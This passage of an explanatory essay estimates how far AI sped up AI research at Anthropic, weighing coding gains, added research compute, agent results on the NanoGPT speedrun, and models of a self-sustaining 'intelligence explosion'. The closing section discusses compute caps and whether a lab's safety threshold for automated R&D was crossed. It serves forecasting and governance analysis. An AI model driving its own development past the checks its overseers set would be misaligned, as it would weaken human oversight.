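so each researcher would achieve about 2.8 times as much. The result barely changes if code is a poor substitute for the rest of the work. At an elasticity of 0.5 between the two, an eightfold rise in code means that researchers code about 23 times as fast but spend only 17 percent of their time on it. The time they save goes to other work, and their total output still rises 2.75-fold.

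AI may write longer code than people do, or produce tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. A rough estimate from METR's trial is that AI code is 1.83 times as long as human code for the same purpose. Kwa finds that this would reduce the gain to about twofold. His central estimate of the gain is around 2.5-fold, though others at METR disagree with his method.

Kwa's figure is for the spring and covers only coding, so it could be consistent with a larger gain by the autumn. Newer models seem to help more. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The study was a pilot on a single task, and because it compared only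 these two models, it didn't measure how much either one helps compared with no AI.

### More labour makes chips worth more

Anthropic's researchers may have needed less extra speed than Cotra thinks because they also got more chips. Tadepalli makes this argument using a formula from Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this formula, the value of an extra chip depends on the amount of labour per chip. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, chips become more valuable, and a lab that can buy them at a constant price will also expand its research compute K-fold. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, or K. On a logarithmic scale, the productivity gain from AI accounts for 55 percent of this speedup and the added compute for 45 percent.

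METR credits 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The split divides that into 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for research compute, with the other 20 percent still unexplained. The split also changes Cotra's arithmetic. If research compute tripled as well, making discoveries three times as fast would take only three times the labour, which is close to Kwa's estimate.

METR's public conclusions are consistent with this, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in research compute. METR also expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments within twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can buy more compute, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of his post.

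It is less clear that growth in Anthropic's research compute sped up. The company's total compute spending had grown about fourfold a year since 2023, but steady growth, even at that rate, doesn't explain a change of pace. Growth may have picked up in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent more on compute than in the whole first half of the year. But that jump came late in the period METR studied, and Anthropic hasn't published how much of the spending went to experiments.

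Tadepalli also acknowledges that extra compute probably gets more expensive as a lab buys more of it. A lab has to outbid other buyers or take chips from customers and training runs. Epoch AI expects the problem to grow, because the top labs may use a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years. Their compute could then grow only about as fast as the world's total supply.

If each extra chip costs more than the last, the lab buys fewer and more of the credit belongs to AI. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the credit would reach 80 percent only if the cost of an extra chip rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of research compute. At those prices, a lab in his model would only double its research compute in response to a tenfold gain in labour. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share would stay below 75 percent even if the cost rose fourfold with each doubling.

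Anthropic might have been slow to expand. For AI to get 80 percent of the credit, the company would need to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, because labs constantly reconsider how to divide their compute.

The exponents are also assumptions. Ho and Whitfill estimate from lab budgets that the exponent on compute is about two-thirds. With that value, the same method would attribute about 27 percent of the acceleration to AI and 53 percent to research compute.

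METR may have credited AI with the benefits of the extra chips on the grounds that Anthropic would not have had enough work for them without AI. That is reasonable for estimating how much progress Anthropic would have lost without AI. Estimating what would happen if the company had the same AI but fewer chips requires Tadepalli's split.

### Ten ideas at once

Anthropic's researchers described AI mainly as a way to try more things. One told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code."

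If one idea in twenty works, a researcher who tests ten at once has a 40 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 5 percent for a researcher who tests one. But testing ten ideas uses ten times as much compute. If AI mostly increases the number of ideas tested at once, it makes the shortage of compute worse without improving the quality of ideas.

AI agents could also make experiments more rigorous. The ablation of easy-to-hard training needed little compute but took a week of the researcher's time, so a researcher in a hurry might well skip it. An agent could set up the twelve runs and check the results, which would remove the main reason for skipping an ablation.

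In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI's contribution was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" (quoted in Kwa). By the autumn, METR still judged that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers had seen "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

The NanoGPT speedrun, where Muon was first developed, allows a more direct comparison between agents and people. METR (2026) uses the speedrun's public record to track agents' and humans' contributions separately over time. Across 82 improvements, contestants cut the training time by a factor of 33, according to The Decoder. Agents had contributed little to that reduction. METR estimated that each 1 percent gain took about 16 hours of human effort, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the full 33-fold speedup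 took roughly 5,600 hours, or less than three years of one person's full-time work.

With plenty of compute, agents did better on a version of the contest that counts training steps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents spent two weeks changing the optimizer and a few related settings. Their roughly 10,000 runs used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. The better agent reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

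This 2 percent gain would have cost about $28,000 at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, or $14,000 for each percent. METR estimated that a 1 percent speed-up on the main contest cost about $2,500 in human labour. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since people also need chips and one gain is measured in steps and the other in seconds. Even so, the agents seem to have made up for weaker ideas by running a very large number of trials.

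Trying thousands of settings also makes it easier to mistake luck for improvement. If chance alone typically moved a result by 10 steps, the best of 10,000 runs with identical settings would look nearly 40 steps better than average. So agents, like people, have to repeat their best runs before claiming an improvement.

More capable models have since done much better. In a later test by Prime Intellect, the baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in about nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent. But a low step count could come from either a new idea or good settings for an old one.

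In a July note, METR (2026) added that such successes are hard to interpret because people mostly report AI's successes and seldom know how much human effort the same gain would have taken. The TasteVal results are more encouraging about AI's judgement, but only on small problems with quick feedback. Nobody has yet shown that an AI system can make the kind of discovery Ilya Sutskever has in mind, a simple new method that changes the direction of the field.

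### Scientists with growing backlogs

Scientists in other fields also seem to be getting ideas faster than they can test them. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, more than said it had shrunk. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that 44 percent of the scientists found their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research.

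AI saved these scientists nearly seven hours a week on average, but nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders.

The survey fits the view that testing limits research, but a growing backlog of hypotheses, like a queue of experiments waiting for chips, may consist mostly of mediocre ideas. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. If so, AI may be adding mostly ordinary ideas.

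AI research is easier to speed up than chemistry or medicine because agents can carry out a whole experiment on a computer, without waiting for cells to grow. But agents need chips instead of a laboratory, so a backlog of experiments increases demand for compute.

### When the bottleneck moves

When AI speeds up one part of research, the slower parts limit overall progress more. Two papers from autumn 2026 examine whether AI could still keep accelerating its own development without more people or chips.

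Cunningham and colleagues add up two feedback loops. Finding one improvement may make the next one easier or harder to find. It also makes the AI more capable, and a more capable AI helps to find further improvements. The acceleration sustains itself if

a + b × c > 1

where a is the percentage by which a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the rate of discovery directly, b is the percentage by which it raises AI capability, and c is the percentage by which a 1 percent gain in capability raises the rate of discovery.

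Suppose a is 0.5, b is 1 and c is 0.6. The total is 1.1, so progress keeps accelerating. If a shortage of chips for experiments then reduces c to 0.4, the total falls to 0.9 and growth gradually slows, even though the AI is as capable as before. A lack of research taste or high-quality data could have the same effect. A lab can overcome a bottleneck if better models bring in more revenue and it spends that money on chips.

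Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has actually made it 9 percent more productive since coding agents arrived. At that rate, a ten-point gain would multiply productivity by about 2.4, short of the roughly 4 needed. But they think the gain per point has been rising, and they published the estimate before METR finished its work at Anthropic.

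*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Tadepalli, distinguishes two kinds of improvement in AI researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of compute. Neither can substitute for the other. Adding AI workers doesn't help with a task that none of them can do, and Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

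Human-only tasks therefore put a ceiling on how much AI labour can achieve. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, unlimited AI labour can multiply research capacity by at most

(1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

With his value of 0.61 for σ, the ceiling is about sixfold when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do nine-tenths. It rises this fast partly because people can concentrate on the tasks AI can't do. If the remaining tenth includes coming up with the important ideas, good ideas still limit research, but each one leads to much more progress.

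Reaching the ceiling takes a lot of AI labour, and Tadepalli finds that efficiency is more likely than capability to limit it. A self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of his simulations, but his model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the compute they need for experiments, which is the main worry of people who think compute limits research. Because the same chips can do either job, a lab with a fixed number of them has to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments.

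### What a limit on research compute would do

Some people want governments to slow AI development by limiting compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed caps on compute for both research and training, and Tadepalli thinks his result strengthens the case for capping research compute. If METR is right about training compute, a cap that only kept training compute from growing faster than before would not have prevented the acceleration at Anthropic.

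A cap on research compute would slow a lab less if labour could easily replace compute. Suppose that better methods supply half of progress and AI makes researchers three times as productive. If research compute also triples, the lab's overall progress doubles. If a cap keeps research compute on its old path, then under Greenblatt's formula discoveries come only 3^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast, and overall progress speeds up about 1.4-fold. The cap would therefore prevent a bit more than half of the acceleration.

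Over a longer period, the elasticity matters far more. If labour can easily replace compute, a cap would hardly matter once AI researchers became good enough; otherwise, it would remain effective. Whitfill and Wu's data could not rule out either possibility.

A cap on computing power would be least effective in a lab limited mainly by a lack of good ideas, since the lab could drop its worst experiments and lose very little. If AI then began to produce better ideas, the cap would start to limit the lab's research. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count the chips that run AI researchers. If they counted only training experiments, a lab could use its other chips to run more AI researchers, which would design smaller experiments and look for ways around the cap.

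Labs' own safety rules raise a similar accounting problem. Anthropic now publishes an estimate of the share of its research that AI leads. Its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI automation, not extra compute, plausibly explains the change. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. If Anthropic subtracted the contribution of research compute as Tadepalli does, it could conclude that AI had not yet doubled its progress, even though it had bought much of that compute because AI made it useful.
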